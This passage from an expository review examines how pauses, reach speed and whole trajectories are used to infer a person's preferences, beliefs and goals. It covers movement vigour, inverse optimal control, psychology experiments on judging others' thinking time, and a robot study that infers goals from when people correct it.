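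All of these delays are much shorter than two seconds. If the stop over the table has a motor cause, that cause is more likely to be pain, stiffness or difficulty getting past the glass than ordinary preparation for a reach. These experiments used reaches with nothing in the way, so they don't show how long people need to plan a route round an obstacle.

### Moving faster towards what one values

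The value people expect to get affects how they move as well as how long they take to start, which complicates the study of preference. Researchers call the speed of a movement and how soon it starts its vigour. Summerside, Shadmehr and Ahmed (2018), in *Vigor of reaching movements*, note that people move their eyes sooner and faster towards a target that comes with a reward. They predicted the same for reaching, reasoning that a reward is worth less the longer it takes to get.

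Shadmehr, Huang and Ahmed (2016), in *A Representation of Effort in Decision-Making and Motor Control*, propose that a single utility, combining reward, effort and time, can account for both the choices animals make and how vigorously they move. They measure effort as the energy a movement uses, which is lowest at a moderate speed. A larger reward makes it worth wasting some energy to get there sooner. A simple utility of this kind, with invented numbers, is

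utility = [R − c(T + 1/T)] / (1 + T)

where R is the value of the drink, T is the duration of the reach in seconds and c is how costly effort is to the person. The energy term is lowest when the reach takes one second. The duration with the highest utility satisfies

1/T = √(R/c + 2) − 1

When c is 1, the person should take 0.41 seconds to reach a drink worth 10 and 0.61 seconds to reach one worth 5. If stiffness doubles c, reaching the drink worth 10 should also take 0.61 seconds. The duration depends only on the ratio of R to c, so someone with a stiff arm who loves coffee can move exactly like someone with a healthy arm who quite likes it. Sensitivity and utility difference were hard to tell apart in the drift-diffusion model in the same way.

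Comparisons of young and older adults suggest that this confusion could happen in practice. Summerside, Courter and colleagues measured energy use in *Effort cost of reaching prompts vigor reduction in older adults* and found that older adults used more energy than young adults to reach at the same speed. The older adults still started reaching earlier when the reward was larger. A helper who took an older person's slow reach for indifference might therefore be misreading the greater effort of moving.

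In a 2019 review, *Movement Vigor as a Reflection of Subjective Economic Utility*, Shadmehr, Reppert and colleagues suggest that vigour may provide a numerical scale of utility, which is hard to get from choices alone. The evidence from eye movements is more modest. In *Saccade vigor partly reflects the subjective economic value of the visual stimulus*, Yoon, Jaleel and colleagues (2019) found that people's eye movements were least vigorous towards images that predicted a loss and most vigorous towards those that predicted a gain. Using vigour, they predicted people's choices correctly about 60% of the time. If two options were otherwise equally likely, that accuracy would raise the probability of identifying the correct one only from 50% to 60%, which is useful over many trials but not very informative about a single reach.

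Some people may also move more vigorously than others. In *Movement Vigor as a Traitlike Attribute of Individuality*, Reppert, Rigas and colleagues (2018) suggest that these differences may reflect a lasting willingness to exert effort. According to older theories, fast movers give up accuracy. On either account, a helper would learn more by comparing the speed of a person's reach with that person's usual speed than with someone else's.

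Choice time depends on the difference in value between the drinks, but the vigour of the reach depends on the value of the chosen drink. Someone who loves both drinks equally should be slow to choose and then quick to reach, while someone who cares little for either should be slow at both. So the reach after a pause may help show whether the person was choosing between two good options or two poor ones, if the helper can rule out stiffness and obstacles.

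### Working backwards from a whole movement

Inverse optimal control uses the whole trajectory to infer what a person is trying to achieve and what it costs them. It is a close relative of inverse reinforcement learning and begins with a model of someone moving as well as they can with imperfect senses and muscles. At each moment, the hand and arm are in a state x, which might include position and velocity. The person sends a command u to their muscles and receives an observation y:

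next x = f(x, u, motor noise)

y = h(x, sensory noise)

The person never knows x exactly. They combine their observations into a belief about it, and choose commands that they expect will keep the total cost low. For a reach, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, use the cost

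J = (final distance from target)² + cv × (final speed)² + ca × (sum of squared commands)

The weight cv represents how much the person minds arriving at speed, and the weight ca represents how much they mind effort. Both are relative to hitting the target, which has a weight of 1.

A researcher who films the reach sees x but not y, u or the belief. The task is to find the costs and noise levels that make the filmed movement most probable. That probability is a product with one factor for each step:

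P(whole movement) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × P(x3 | x1, x2) × …

Each factor depends on all the earlier positions, because these contain clues about what the person believed. The calculation would be hopeless if the researcher had to consider the whole history afresh at every step. Both groups avoid this by tracking the state and the belief together. If the researcher knew both at one moment, earlier moments would tell them nothing more about the next. The procedure is then:

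1. Choose trial values for the unknown costs and noise levels.
2. Work out how a person with those values would best move and best update their belief.
3. Predict the next position, allowing for everything the person might currently believe.
4. Record how probable the actual next position was under that prediction.
5. Use the actual position to narrow down what the person believes, and return to step 3.
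6. At the end of the movement, multiply the probabilities, then try other values until the product is as large as possible.

An invented example shows how this can separate poor sight from effort. A cup is 10 cm from someone's hand, and at each step they move half the distance they believe remains. They judge the distance with a typical error of 2 cm, and their muscles add a typical error of 0.5 cm. The researcher, who knows the true distance, predicts a first step of 5 cm, give or take 1.1 cm. The hand moves 4 cm, so the researcher can estimate that the person thought the cup was 8.4 cm away, give or take 0.9 cm.

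But perhaps this person is more averse to effort and covers only 40% of the remaining distance at each step. A first step of 4 cm is then exactly what the researcher would expect, and it is 1.8 times as probable as it would be if the person had misjudged the distance. The next step helps to decide between these explanations, because a better look corrects a misjudged distance but doesn't change an aversion to effort. Suppose the hand is now close enough for the person to see the remaining 6 cm accurately, and it moves 3 cm. This is about twice as probable if they cover half the remaining distance each time as if they cover 40%. Together, the two steps slightly favour the misjudgement, by a factor of 1.2. Many reaches of many steps each would give a much clearer answer.

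### Recovering costs when the noise is known

Schultheis and colleagues applied this approach to movements with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, like the squared terms above. They added noise that grows with the strength of the command and with the size of what the person senses, as it does in human muscles and senses. This noise makes the exact calculation intractable, so at each step they replaced the true distribution with a bell curve of the same mean and variance.

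The researchers first simulated single-joint reaches and tried to recover the penalties on effort, final speed and final acceleration. With 100 reaches, the typical error was between 0.02 and 0.03 on a logarithmic scale, or a few per cent. An analysis that ignored how noise depends on signal strength had an error of 1.77. Even when given the correct average noise level, which the researchers wouldn't know for a real person, this simpler analysis had an error of 0.70, so its estimates were typically wrong by a factor of at least two. A wrong assumption about how muscle noise varies can therefore lead to a badly wrong conclusion about what someone cares about.

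In another test, the method used only the hand's position over 20 simulated reaches and still recovered fairly accurately what the simulated person believed about their hand's position, speed and acceleration. It also recovered the cost of effort in simulated eye movements, with a few outliers, and in 2,000 randomly generated control problems.

The only real data in the paper come from a rhesus monkey that reached for targets and held its hand there to get a reward. Simulations with the fitted costs looked convincingly like the monkey's reaches. This shows that the model can reproduce real movement, but not that the fitted costs are right, because nobody knows the monkey's true costs.

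In all these examples, the researchers took the noise levels as given and estimated only the costs, because scientists who study movement often have good measurements of noise but know little about the costs. An analyst can also use the same equations to estimate the noise, but these examples don't show how well that works.

### Estimating noise and costs together

Straub and colleagues estimated both at once, and extended the method to movements that don't follow linear rules, such as those of an arm with two joints, where the position of the hand is a nonlinear function of the joint angles. They treated the movement as approximately linear near the observed trajectory, which also avoids solving the whole control problem again for each set of trial values.

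They tested the method on four tasks: reaching with a two-jointed arm, walking to a target, swinging a pendulum upright, and moving a cart while balancing a pole on it. In each task they estimated the penalties on effort and final speed, the motor noise and the sensory noise. They simulated 50 movements for each of 100 combinations of these values. They compared the method with an older approach that allows for randomness in a person's actions but assumes the person knows exactly where everything is.

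| Task | Median error, new method | Median error, older approach |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Cart and pole | 41% | 382% |

The errors are proportions of the true values. The older approach did especially badly on the noise levels, even when the researchers gave it the true commands. But the simulated people followed the new method's assumptions, which favoured it in the comparison. The paper includes no human or animal data, so an 11% error in simulated reaches is best read as what the method could achieve with real reaches if the model were correct.

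### Moving in order to see

A person may act differently because they need information or because they like what they are doing. To test whether their method can tell these apart, Straub and colleagues used a task in which an agent has to stop at a target in a dark part of a room. The agent sees its own position with an error whose standard deviation is

σ × (horizontal distance from the light)

If σ is 0.2, the error is 1 unit at a distance of 5 from the light and 0.2 at a distance of 1. An agent that wants to stop in the right place should therefore first move away from the target towards the light, find out where it is, and then go back. The model also includes a cost of c times the squared distance from the light, to allow for an agent that simply likes being near it. If c is positive, the agent would go there even with nothing to learn.

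One simulation consisted of 100 movements by an agent with poor sight and no liking for the light (σ = 0.2 and c = 0). The new method estimated both values fairly well, so its estimates explained the detour by the agent's need to see. The older approach assumes that the agent sees perfectly, so its estimates wrongly implied that the agent liked that side of the room. An observer who forgets that someone may not be able to see can easily interpret a search for information as a preference.

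In an appendix, the researchers report a wider test with less clear results. Across 100 other combinations of values, the two methods estimated the liking for the light about equally well, and the older method located the target more accurately. The new method's clear advantage was that it could estimate σ, which the older method could not. In these combinations c was always above zero, so they don't repeat the case in the example, where there was no liking for the light. But the results suggest that the new method is better at measuring poor sight than preferences.

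Another simulation in the appendix may help explain this. An agent that takes its future uncertainty into account goes to the light even if it has no liking for the light, and adding one changes its path very little, so the path contains little information about c. An agent that ignores its uncertainty when planning goes to the light only if it likes being there. How to interpret the detour therefore depends on whether the agent plans ahead to reduce its uncertainty. In their main analysis, Straub and colleagues assume that it does.

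The agent in this task changes its route, whereas a person at the kitchen table may slow down or stop to see better. The method could in principle represent this, because velocity can be part of the state and sensory noise can depend on the state. An analyst could therefore specify that people see less clearly while their hand is moving fast. A person who plans ahead would then slow down where a clearer view matters most, and the analyst could attribute the slowing to poor sight. If the analyst left out the link between speed and sight, they would have to explain the slowing another way, perhaps as a strong aversion to effort. Straub and colleagues did not test such a case.

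### What the analyst must already know

The analyst needs to know the form of the cost function before starting. In the reaching task, the method estimates how much the person minds effort and final speed, but the analyst has already assumed that the person minds these things and where they want their hand to end up. If someone stops out of courtesy, or because the coffee is hot, the cost function has no term for that reason, and the fitting procedure will assign the delay to whichever cost or noise level best reproduces it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a longer recording can't remove this dependence on the analyst's assumptions.

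The analyst also has to specify how the arm moves and what kind of noise affects it, even if the amount of noise is unknown. Straub and colleagues warn that when many quantities are unknown, different combinations of values may explain the same movements equally well.

The fixed length of the movements is a particular drawback when explaining a pause. In the 2023 reaching task, every reach lasts 50 steps, and the cost function depends on the hand's position and speed at the last step. The simulated person can move slowly at first and quickly later, but can't decide to take longer. To treat the two-second pause over the table as the person's choice, the analyst would have to add a cost of time and let the duration vary, as the models of vigour do.

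The cost function also has a single target from start to finish. Someone who wavers between work and sleep might drift towards the coffee, then the camomile, then back. An analyst who assumed the person wanted the coffee all along would probably attribute the drifting to noise in the person's muscles or eyes.

An unreadable label causes a different problem for the method, which represents a belief as a bell curve with a single peak. That is reasonable for someone unsure how far away a cup is. But a person who can't read the labels has a belief with two peaks, because the coffee is either on the left or on the right, not in between. Straub and colleagues expect their method to be inaccurate for beliefs like this, and suggest replacing the bell curve with a large collection of sample beliefs, which could cluster around both cups.

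## Experiments on how people explain another person's pause

People explain one another's pauses without fitting a model. A helper in the kitchen would probably have some idea why the hand had stopped before the two-second pause ended. Psychologists study these judgements by showing people a pause and asking how they interpret it. Researchers have learned a good deal about which explanations observers give and whether a mathematical model can predict them, but much less about whether the explanations are correct, because the person who pauses is usually a cartoon character or someone filmed making choices at set times.

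### Reasoning backwards from a choice between two bowls

Gates and colleagues propose that observers have a rough understanding of how preference affects speed, and reason backwards from it. In their model, an observer assumes that other people choose by a drift-diffusion process, and applies Bayes' rule to the choice and the time it took. Before the choice, the observer treats the utility of each item as a random draw from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When the person takes item a at time t, the observer works out

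P(ua − ub | a at time t) ∝ P(ua − ub) × P(a at time t | ua − ub)

The researchers calculated this numerically, but with noise of 1 and fixed thresholds it has a simple form. The observer's new belief about the utility difference is another bell curve, with a mean of

θβ / (½ + β²t)

Gates and colleagues fitted the model to their first two experiments with a fixed threshold θ of 2.08 and a fixed sensitivity β of 0.42. With these values, the expected utility difference is 0.85 after a 3-second choice, 0.63 after 5 seconds, 0.50 after 7 and 0.42 after 9. The observer still assigns a 19% probability to the person having taken the item they like less when the choice takes 3 seconds, and 27% when it takes 9.

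In Experiment 1, 481 people each watched eight short videos. In each one, a person pulled away two sheets of paper to uncover bowls labelled A and B, looked from one to the other, and reached into one of them 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds after the video began. Viewers then rated the person's preference on a slider from "strongly prefers A" to "strongly prefers B". The researchers excluded 66 viewers as inattentive because they had said more than once that the person preferred the item not taken.

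The remaining 415 viewers rated preference on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strong). Their ratings fell by 2.9 points for each extra second, from about 36 at 3 seconds to about 19 at 9 seconds. The model also predicts that ratings fall by about half. Roughly one viewer in ten ignored the time and always gave the chosen item the highest rating.

Observers can also combine two delays to predict a choice they have not seen. Suppose a person takes coffee over water in 3 seconds and coffee over camomile in 9. The choices alone don't show whether the person would take camomile over water, but the longer delay suggests that camomile is closer to coffee in value, and therefore better than water. In Experiment 2, 478 people watched pairs of videos with this structure, again with unnamed items in bowls, and on average they gave the predicted item a 58% chance of being chosen.

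In other pairs of videos, the person chose each of the other two items over the common one, one quickly and the other slowly. Viewers gave the quickly chosen item a 65% chance, although the model predicts the same confidence as before. When the choices alone settled the order, the figures were 75% and 72%. Viewers therefore used the times, but gave them less weight than the choices.

### Explanations the viewers could not give

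Viewers could only describe the person's feelings about two items, so they had to either treat a delay as evidence about preference or ignore it. Beside the video, they read that someone had just asked the person which item they wanted. They read nothing about a poor view, an awkward reach or a distraction. Experiment 1 shows that people will interpret a delay as weak preference when the question is about preference, but not that they would choose that explanation over the others.

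The model has the same restriction. It doesn't include non-decision time, so the time spent uncovering the bowls and reaching into one counts as time spent deciding. If someone made up their mind in 3 seconds but took another 6 to reach the bowl because of a stiff hand, the expected utility difference would be 0.42 instead of 0.85. An observer who reasoned this way would think the preference was about half as strong as the decision time alone implied.

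Outside the laboratory, people can often use the situation to explain a pause. Richardson and Keil (2022), in *Thinking takes time*, list earlier findings that adults interpret a slow reply to a request as reluctance, a slow answer to a trivia question as a failure of memory, and a slow choice between two things as indecision. People also seem to drop an explanation when they know of a better one. By the age of two and a half, children who hear a speaker say "uh" tend to look towards an unfamiliar object, as if they expect the speaker to name something difficult. But listeners don't draw this conclusion if they know that the speaker often forgets the names of ordinary things. Similarly, a helper who knew about the stiff hand might stop treating the pause as a sign of indifference, but the viewers of the bowls had no such knowledge.

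### Telling observers that the person is careful or careless

Gates and colleagues tested whether observers consider caution as a rival cause of a pause. In the formula above, the expected utility difference is proportional to the threshold. If a careful person's threshold is twice as high, the observer should infer twice as strong a preference from the same delay, because evidence has to accumulate twice as fast to reach the threshold in that time.

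In Experiment 3, participants read before each video that the person in it either cared about being meticulous and cautious or was fine with being careless and inattentive. Experiment 4A replaced the videos with text messages, in which a friend mentioned either that the person was careful about such things or that they had had a rough day. The person then answered after 2 or 8.9 seconds. Experiment 4B used short written descriptions, in which the person answered immediately or "after awhile".

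| Experiment | People | Rating scale | Effect of a faster choice | Effect of caution | Extra effect of speed for a careful person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (videos) | 481 | 0–100 | +4.1 | +11.5 | 2.6, not significant |
| 4A (text messages) | 480 | 0–50 | +10.5 | +2.5 | 1.6, significant |
| 4B (descriptions) | 481 | 0–50 | +4.8 | +9.0 | 0.8, not significant |

In all three experiments, observers inferred a stronger preference when the choice was fast and when they had read that the person was careful. Both effects are consistent with the model, but the effect of caution could also have a simpler explanation, if people assume that someone who takes care over a choice cares more about what they get.

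The last column is a better test, because the model predicts that speed matters more for a careful person. With the fitted values, the expected difference falls from 0.85 to 0.42 between 3 and 9 seconds, and with twice the threshold it falls from 1.70 to 0.84. Observers showed this pattern only weakly. The extra effect of speed for a careful person was 28.5 points in a pilot with 13 people, but 2.6 in the full experiment. In Experiment 3, the overall effect of speed was also smaller than predicted. At any threshold, the formula roughly halves the inferred preference between 3 and 9 seconds, but average ratings fell only from about 63 to about 59.

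Gates and colleagues report that a linear ballistic accumulator fitted the results of Experiment 3 better than a drift-diffusion model did, and fitted the first two experiments equally well. Their evidence therefore supports the general idea that people link speed to preference more strongly than it supports the claim that people reason with a drift-diffusion model.

Many people did not accept the description of the person as careless. When the researchers asked how the person in the video was feeling, 80% of viewers gave the answer that matched the description at least three times out of four for the careful person, but only 54% did so for the careless one. Several commented that the person looked focused. The gap was wider with text messages, where there was no face to see, at 67% and 25%. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who made more than two mistakes in eight, but this would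 have removed 44% of the people in Experiment 3. They kept everyone and report similar results with the exclusions.

One reason they suggest is that a pause of about nine seconds seems too long for a careless person. If so, observers were treating the pause as evidence about caution as well as preference. That would be sensible, but it would mean that the description did not fix the threshold in observers' minds, although the model assumes it did.

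### Predicting how long someone should need to think

To attribute a pause to distraction, an observer needs some idea of how long the task should take without it. In *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation*, Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2023) estimated this time for Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides toy cars forwards and backwards on a six-by-six grid to get a red car to the exit. Each puzzle needs a different amount of thought, so the researchers could show the same pause before an easy puzzle and a hard one.

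They wrote a program that solves the puzzles in the way an efficient person might. It starts from the move that would free the red car. If other cars are in the way, moving each of them becomes a smaller goal, which may require moving further cars. The program chooses what to work on by estimating costs:

cost of clearing a blockage = cost of the cheapest move that clears it

cost of a move = 1 + cost of clearing everything in its way + 1 if it blocks a later move

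Suppose two cars block the red one. The first can slide away at once, at a cost of 1. The second can't move until another car does, so clearing it costs 2. Freeing the red car then costs 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

The program usually picks the option it rates best, with a little randomness. It rarely looks more than one move ahead when rating options, so it sometimes follows a series of moves that can't solve the puzzle and has to start again. The researchers measure thinking by the number of moves the program considers, and they run it many times to get a range of possible amounts for each puzzle.

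To estimate how long each mental move takes, the researchers asked five people to solve four puzzles each in their heads. They settled on an average of 1.8 seconds per move, with a standard deviation of 0.65. A puzzle that needs 4 mental moves should therefore take about 7 seconds, and one that needs 8 about 14. A 15-second pause leaves about 8 seconds unexplained before the easier puzzle and almost none before the harder one. This accounts for planning difficulty more fully than the drift-diffusion model can, because that model doesn't separate planning time from the rest of t0.

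### Daydreaming and remembering

Berke and colleagues then tested whether observers reason in this way. In one experiment, 120 people watched videos in which a puzzle stayed still for a while, then the words "Got it!" appeared, followed by an animation of the solution. Observers were told that a character called Alex was solving the puzzles and sometimes daydreamed during the pause. They judged how much of the pause Alex had spent daydreaming. There were 12 puzzles, each with three different pauses, and 40 people judged each of the 36 videos.

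In a second experiment with 120 people, the pauses lasted between 1 and 10 seconds. Observers were now told that Alex had solved all the puzzles before and might remember all, some or none of each solution. They judged how much Alex had remembered.

The researchers compared the average judgement for each video with the predictions of three models, using correlations.

| Model | Assumption about the solver | Daydreaming | Remembering |
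|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient solver | Considers the most promising moves first | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Exhaustive search | Works through the possible moves in order, promising or not | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Length of solution | None; uses only the number of moves in the solution | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The efficient solver predicted judgements reliably better than either alternative in both experiments, even though the researchers had fitted the solution-length model directly to the judgements. Observers seem to estimate how much thinking a puzzle needs and to expect others to think about it efficiently.

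The experiment's design produced some of this agreement. Before the test, observers watched two warm-up videos in which the pauses matched the model's average predictions, and learned that this was Alex's normal speed. The results are therefore good evidence that people adjust for each puzzle's difficulty, but weaker evidence that they know how many seconds a puzzle should take.

The instructions also ruled out most possible causes of a pause. Alex always wanted to free the red car, the whole puzzle was in view, and no hand movement was involved. That left thinking and daydreaming in one experiment, and thinking and remembering in the other. So a 10-second pause before a puzzle that needs 14 seconds of thought suggests concentration if the alternative is daydreaming, but partial memory if the alternative is remembering.

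An earlier study from the same series, *Thinking about thinking through inverse reasoning* (Berke and Jara-Ettinger, 2021), asked people to infer the mental causes of an agent's pauses as it found its way through a maze. These pauses came in the middle of movement, so they are closer to a hand stopping over a table. The study reports that a model based on the same principle of efficient thinking predicted people's judgements. A later preprint, *People Reconstruct Others' Cognitive Processes by Representing Their Minds as Computational Systems*, develops the approach under the name Bayesian Inverse Reasoning. It argues that earlier models of social reasoning dealt only with what other people know and want, not with what their minds are doing.

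### Guessing a goal from thinking time

The time someone takes to plan can also be a clue to their goal. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, give the example of a security guard who sees a person stop for a long time outside a locked door. The guard might infer that the person wants to enter the room behind it, because someone on their way to the lounge would have had no reason to stop.

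Similarly, in the kitchen, if the tall glass blocks the coffee but not the camomile, a long pause before the person reaches is some evidence that they want the coffee. A helper who considered only preference would take the pause to mean that the person had little preference between the two drinks.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Goal Recognition with Timing Information* (2023), presented an algorithm that uses thinking time as well as actions to infer a goal. Adding the times improved its inferences, sometimes substantially when it had seen few actions. The 2024 study set out to measure how much human observers rely on each kind of information. It used the formula

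P(goal | actions, times) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(times | goal)

Multiplying the last two terms assumes that actions and thinking times are independent once the goal is known. This is a simplification, since someone who thinks longer may find a better move.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 100 people and analysed the results of 95. Participants first tried to solve 23 puzzles from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes a box to a marked position. Nine of the puzzles were impossible. Participants then saw the same maps with two possible goals marked and judged which goal another player was aiming for. On some trials they saw only the map, and on others they also saw the player's first moves, including one key step taken after a short or a long pause.

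To predict thinking times, the researchers used a planner that searches a limited number of moves ahead, acts and then plans again. They converted its computing steps into seconds so that its total time over all the puzzles matched the human total. The planner can therefore be tested only on how thinking time differs between puzzles.

| Goal of the solver | Average time, people | Average time, planner |
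|---|---|---|
| Easy goal | 2.84 s | 1.41 s |
| Hard goal | 7.75 s | 8.24 s |
| Goal with one good path | 5.94 s | 5.68 s |
| Goal with two competing paths | 6.83 s | 7.04 s |

Solvers spent almost three times as long on the hard goals as on the easy ones. Choosing between two paths added less than a second.

Observers used thinking time mainly where it had made a large difference to solvers. When one goal was easy and the other hard, they gave the easy goal a probability of 0.69 before seeing any moves, 0.86 when the player made the key move after a short pause, and 0.75 when the player made it after a long one. The move suggested the easy goal, and the long pause partly cancelled that effect. With competing paths, observers gave the goal with only one good path a probability of 0.50 beforehand, 0.58 after a short pause and 0.56 after a long one, so the length of the pause hardly mattered.

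That may have been a reasonable way to judge. Suppose solving times for both goals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 seconds (an invented figure), and an observer has no other evidence. A pause of 7.75 seconds would raise the probability of the hard goal from 50% to 79%. A pause of 6.83 seconds would raise the probability of the goal with two paths from 50% to only 51%, so an observer would lose almost no information by ignoring the time in that case.

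When the moves clearly pointed to one goal, they mattered far more than anything else. In maps designed to test this, the probability of the solvable goal fell from 0.56 to 0.24 if the player moved towards the impossible goal and rose to 0.81 if the player moved towards the solvable one. Across all the maps, the best model of observers' judgements combined the planner's predictions about actions with an initial preference for easier goals, and left out thinking times. Including the times improved the predictions only for the maps with an easy and a hard goal.

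In this experiment a pause could only indicate planning, because the whole map was visible and the instructions included two goals and no distractions. The player could be trying to reach something impossible but was never undecided between the two positions, so the experiment doesn't show whether observers would recognise that a player was undecided about a goal.

Observers can also recognise poor planning from actions alone. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed people a player who had to collect a gem from behind locked doors. In one example, the player used its only key on the first of two doors and could no longer reach the red gem. As soon as the first door opened, observers recognised that the player wanted the red gem. A model that assumed the player plans only a few steps ahead made the same inference, but a model that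 assumed the player plans the whole route shifted towards a gem that was still within reach. The analysis used judgements from only 18 people. The result suggests that a helper could sometimes learn about planning difficulty from what a person does after a pause, for example if they reach for the coffee and find that the glass is in the way.

### What children infer from a fast or slow answer

Richardson and Keil tested whether children also understand that thinking takes time. They used a game in which a driver has to collect every treasure on a map by the shortest route, without collecting two of the same colour or shape in a row. Participants watched someone look at a map and then, after about 3 or 20 seconds, signal that they thought they knew the route. The experimenters never mentioned time or difficulty.

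In the first experiment, 90 children aged 5 to 10 and 45 adults judged whether each player was remembering the answer from the day before or working it out for the first time. They rated each player on a scale from 1 (definitely remembering) to 4 (definitely working it out).

| Age group | After 3 seconds | After 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 2.13 | 2.75 |
| 8–10 | 1.80 | 3.21 |
| Adults | 1.47 | 3.45 |

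All three groups attributed fast answers to memory and slow ones to working it out, and the difference grew with age. But the five- and six-year-olds, taken separately, did no better than chance. The experimenters then introduced two players who had never seen the map. One wore special glasses that showed the answer, and the other played fair. When an answer came after 3 seconds, 71% of the younger children, 84% of the older ones and 91% of adults decided the player with the glasses had given it.

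In another experiment, participants knew that everyone was playing for the first time and judged whether each player had found the right route. All age groups thought that a player who answered after 3 seconds had probably made a mistake.

In the last experiment, participants saw an easy map and a hard one and guessed which one the player was looking at. Children aged 6 to 8 inferred from a fast answer that it was the easy map. After a slow answer, the children were close to undecided, while adults were almost certain that it was the hard one.

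Participants therefore explained the same 3-second pause by memory, cheating, a mistake or an easy puzzle, depending on which explanations the experimenters had offered. These were all reasonable answers, but if people adapt this easily, an experiment that offers two explanations can't establish which one they would think of first in a kitchen. Richardson and Keil did not let observers choose among an unsettled goal, a poor view, a difficult movement and a weak preference. Neither did Gates, Zhang or Berke and their colleagues in the experiments with bowls, boxes and toy cars.

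### Whether the observers are right

A model can correlate highly with observers' judgements even when both are wrong, so the correlation is evidence only about how people judge. Alex did not exist, so no answer about Alex's daydreaming could be correct or incorrect. If a real person had solved the puzzles at the same speeds without ever daydreaming, observers given the same instructions would presumably have answered in much the same way, and the correlation with the model would still have been about 0.92. The person filmed with the bowls chose at set times between unnamed items, so Gates and colleagues had no known preference to check the ratings against.

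The Sokoban experiment comes closer to testing accuracy, because the researchers knew how long real people took to solve the same puzzles. Observers were right to expect longer pauses before hard goals, but the experiment doesn't show how often they would identify a particular solver's goal from a single pause.

Observers might wrongly assume that other people think at the same speed as they do, in which case fast solvers would suspect daydreaming too readily. Berke, Sterling and colleagues (*No signatures of first-person biases in Theory of Mind judgments about thinking*, 2024) tested this with 300 people, who judged Alex's daydreaming and then solved six other Rush Hour puzzles. All but six participants reported trying to solve Alex's puzzles in their heads while they watched.

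Among 202 people who had solved the four easiest test puzzles, the correlation between their own solving time and their judgements of daydreaming was 0.02. The expected bias would have made the correlation negative, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.16, so any such bias was probably small. A second analysis of 282 people, adjusted for the difficulty of the puzzles each person had solved, gave a correlation of 0.04. Observers may have judged difficulty from the solution shown at the end of each video rather than from their own attempt. The result largely rules out one likely source of error, but it doesn't show that the judgements were accurate.

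Richardson and Keil found that adults and older children thought players who took 20 seconds had probably found the right route. The researchers point out that the puzzles were too complex to solve in 20 seconds except by luck, so this looks like a mistake. People correctly expected thinking to take time but underestimated how much these puzzles needed.

An observer can also be wrong about the person rather than the task. Richardson and Keil retell a story in which a colleague asked the mathematician John von Neumann how far a fly travels going back and forth between two approaching bicycles until they meet. The slow method is to add up an infinite series of shorter and shorter trips, and the quick one is to work out how long the bicycles take to meet. Von Neumann answered at once, and the colleague concluded that he had heard the trick before, but von Neumann replied that he had added up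 the series.

The best evidence that observers can explain a pause correctly comes from games with real players. Gates and colleagues describe an experiment by Frydman and Krajbich in which players used a private clue and other players' earlier choices to work out which of two states their game was in. Players chose more slowly when their own clue conflicted with the earlier choices. When those earlier choices were wrong, players who could see the response times were more likely to trust their own clues. They had correctly taken slowness as a sign of doubt, which in this game was doubt about a fact rather than a weak preference.

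In a bargaining game, Konovalov and Krajbich found that players used response times to infer their opponents' preferences, and did better as a result. This supports inferring preference from speed, but the game's rules gave opponents few other reasons to be slow. A kitchen has no such rules, and the person in it may want a helper to think well of them. Gates and colleagues cite research by Jordan and others in which people seemed to consider how their decisions would affect others' judgments of them, in order to appear trustworthy. Someone who takes the offered cup at once may be trying to look grateful, and the lack of a pause would then be poor evidence that they like the drink.

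## Pauses when people and robots work together

A robot that works beside people has to respond to their pauses as they happen, and the people have to make sense of the robot's pauses. Engineers have studied both, often with real robot arms and shared tasks. These experiments are closer to working in a kitchen than experiments with key presses or toy cars are, but the experimenters usually decide the goal in advance, so pauses rarely have to do with what the person wants.

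### Inferring a goal from the moment someone steps in

A person who sees a robot making a mistake can take hold of its arm and move it. In most earlier methods, the robot learns from where the person moves the arm. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, asked whether the robot can also learn from when the person steps in.

They used data from 120 people, each of whom supervised a robot arm for an hour while it tried 64 times to put a block into a hole of the right colour. The data contain 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections. The researchers had planned some of the robot's movements to end slightly off target or at the wrong hole, and had made some movements harder to interpret. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, it followed preset paths, and everyone received the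 full bonus.

The first step was to predict when someone would step in. For each moment of the robot's path, the researchers calculated seven features:

- how closely its direction matched that of a smooth path to the goal
- how far it was from the position such a path would have reached
- whether it was heading straight for the goal
- how steady its direction was
- how clearly its movement revealed where it was going
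- how far it still had to go
- how efficient its path was

They trained a neural network to turn these features into the probability that a correction had occurred by each moment. Subtracting the probability for one moment from the probability for the next gives the chance of a correction in between. The network predicted corrections better than one that used only efficiency, the usual assumption in this field.

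The second step was to turn the prediction round with Bayes' rule. If every goal is equally likely beforehand, then

P(goal | time of correction, path) ∝ P(time of correction | goal, path)

Suppose a robot is carrying a block towards the red hole and a person takes hold of its arm halfway there. The chance of a correction at about that moment might be 30% if the block belonged in the blue hole and 5% if it belonged in the red one. With these invented figures, the timing alone raises the probability that the block belongs in the blue hole from 50% to 86%. Wang and colleagues made this kind of calculation for possible goals 1 cm apart over an area of 40 by 60 cm.

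They combined the timing with where the person first grasped the arm and which way they began to push it. To judge the results, they simulated 100,000 drops of each shape of block, which showed where the robot could release it successfully. When they left out corrections from the last 10%, 20% or 30% of the path, timing and first push together gave a better estimate than either alone. When they included those late corrections, the combined estimate was worse than the one from the first push alone. Once they knew where the person had let go of the arm, timing didn't improve the estimate.

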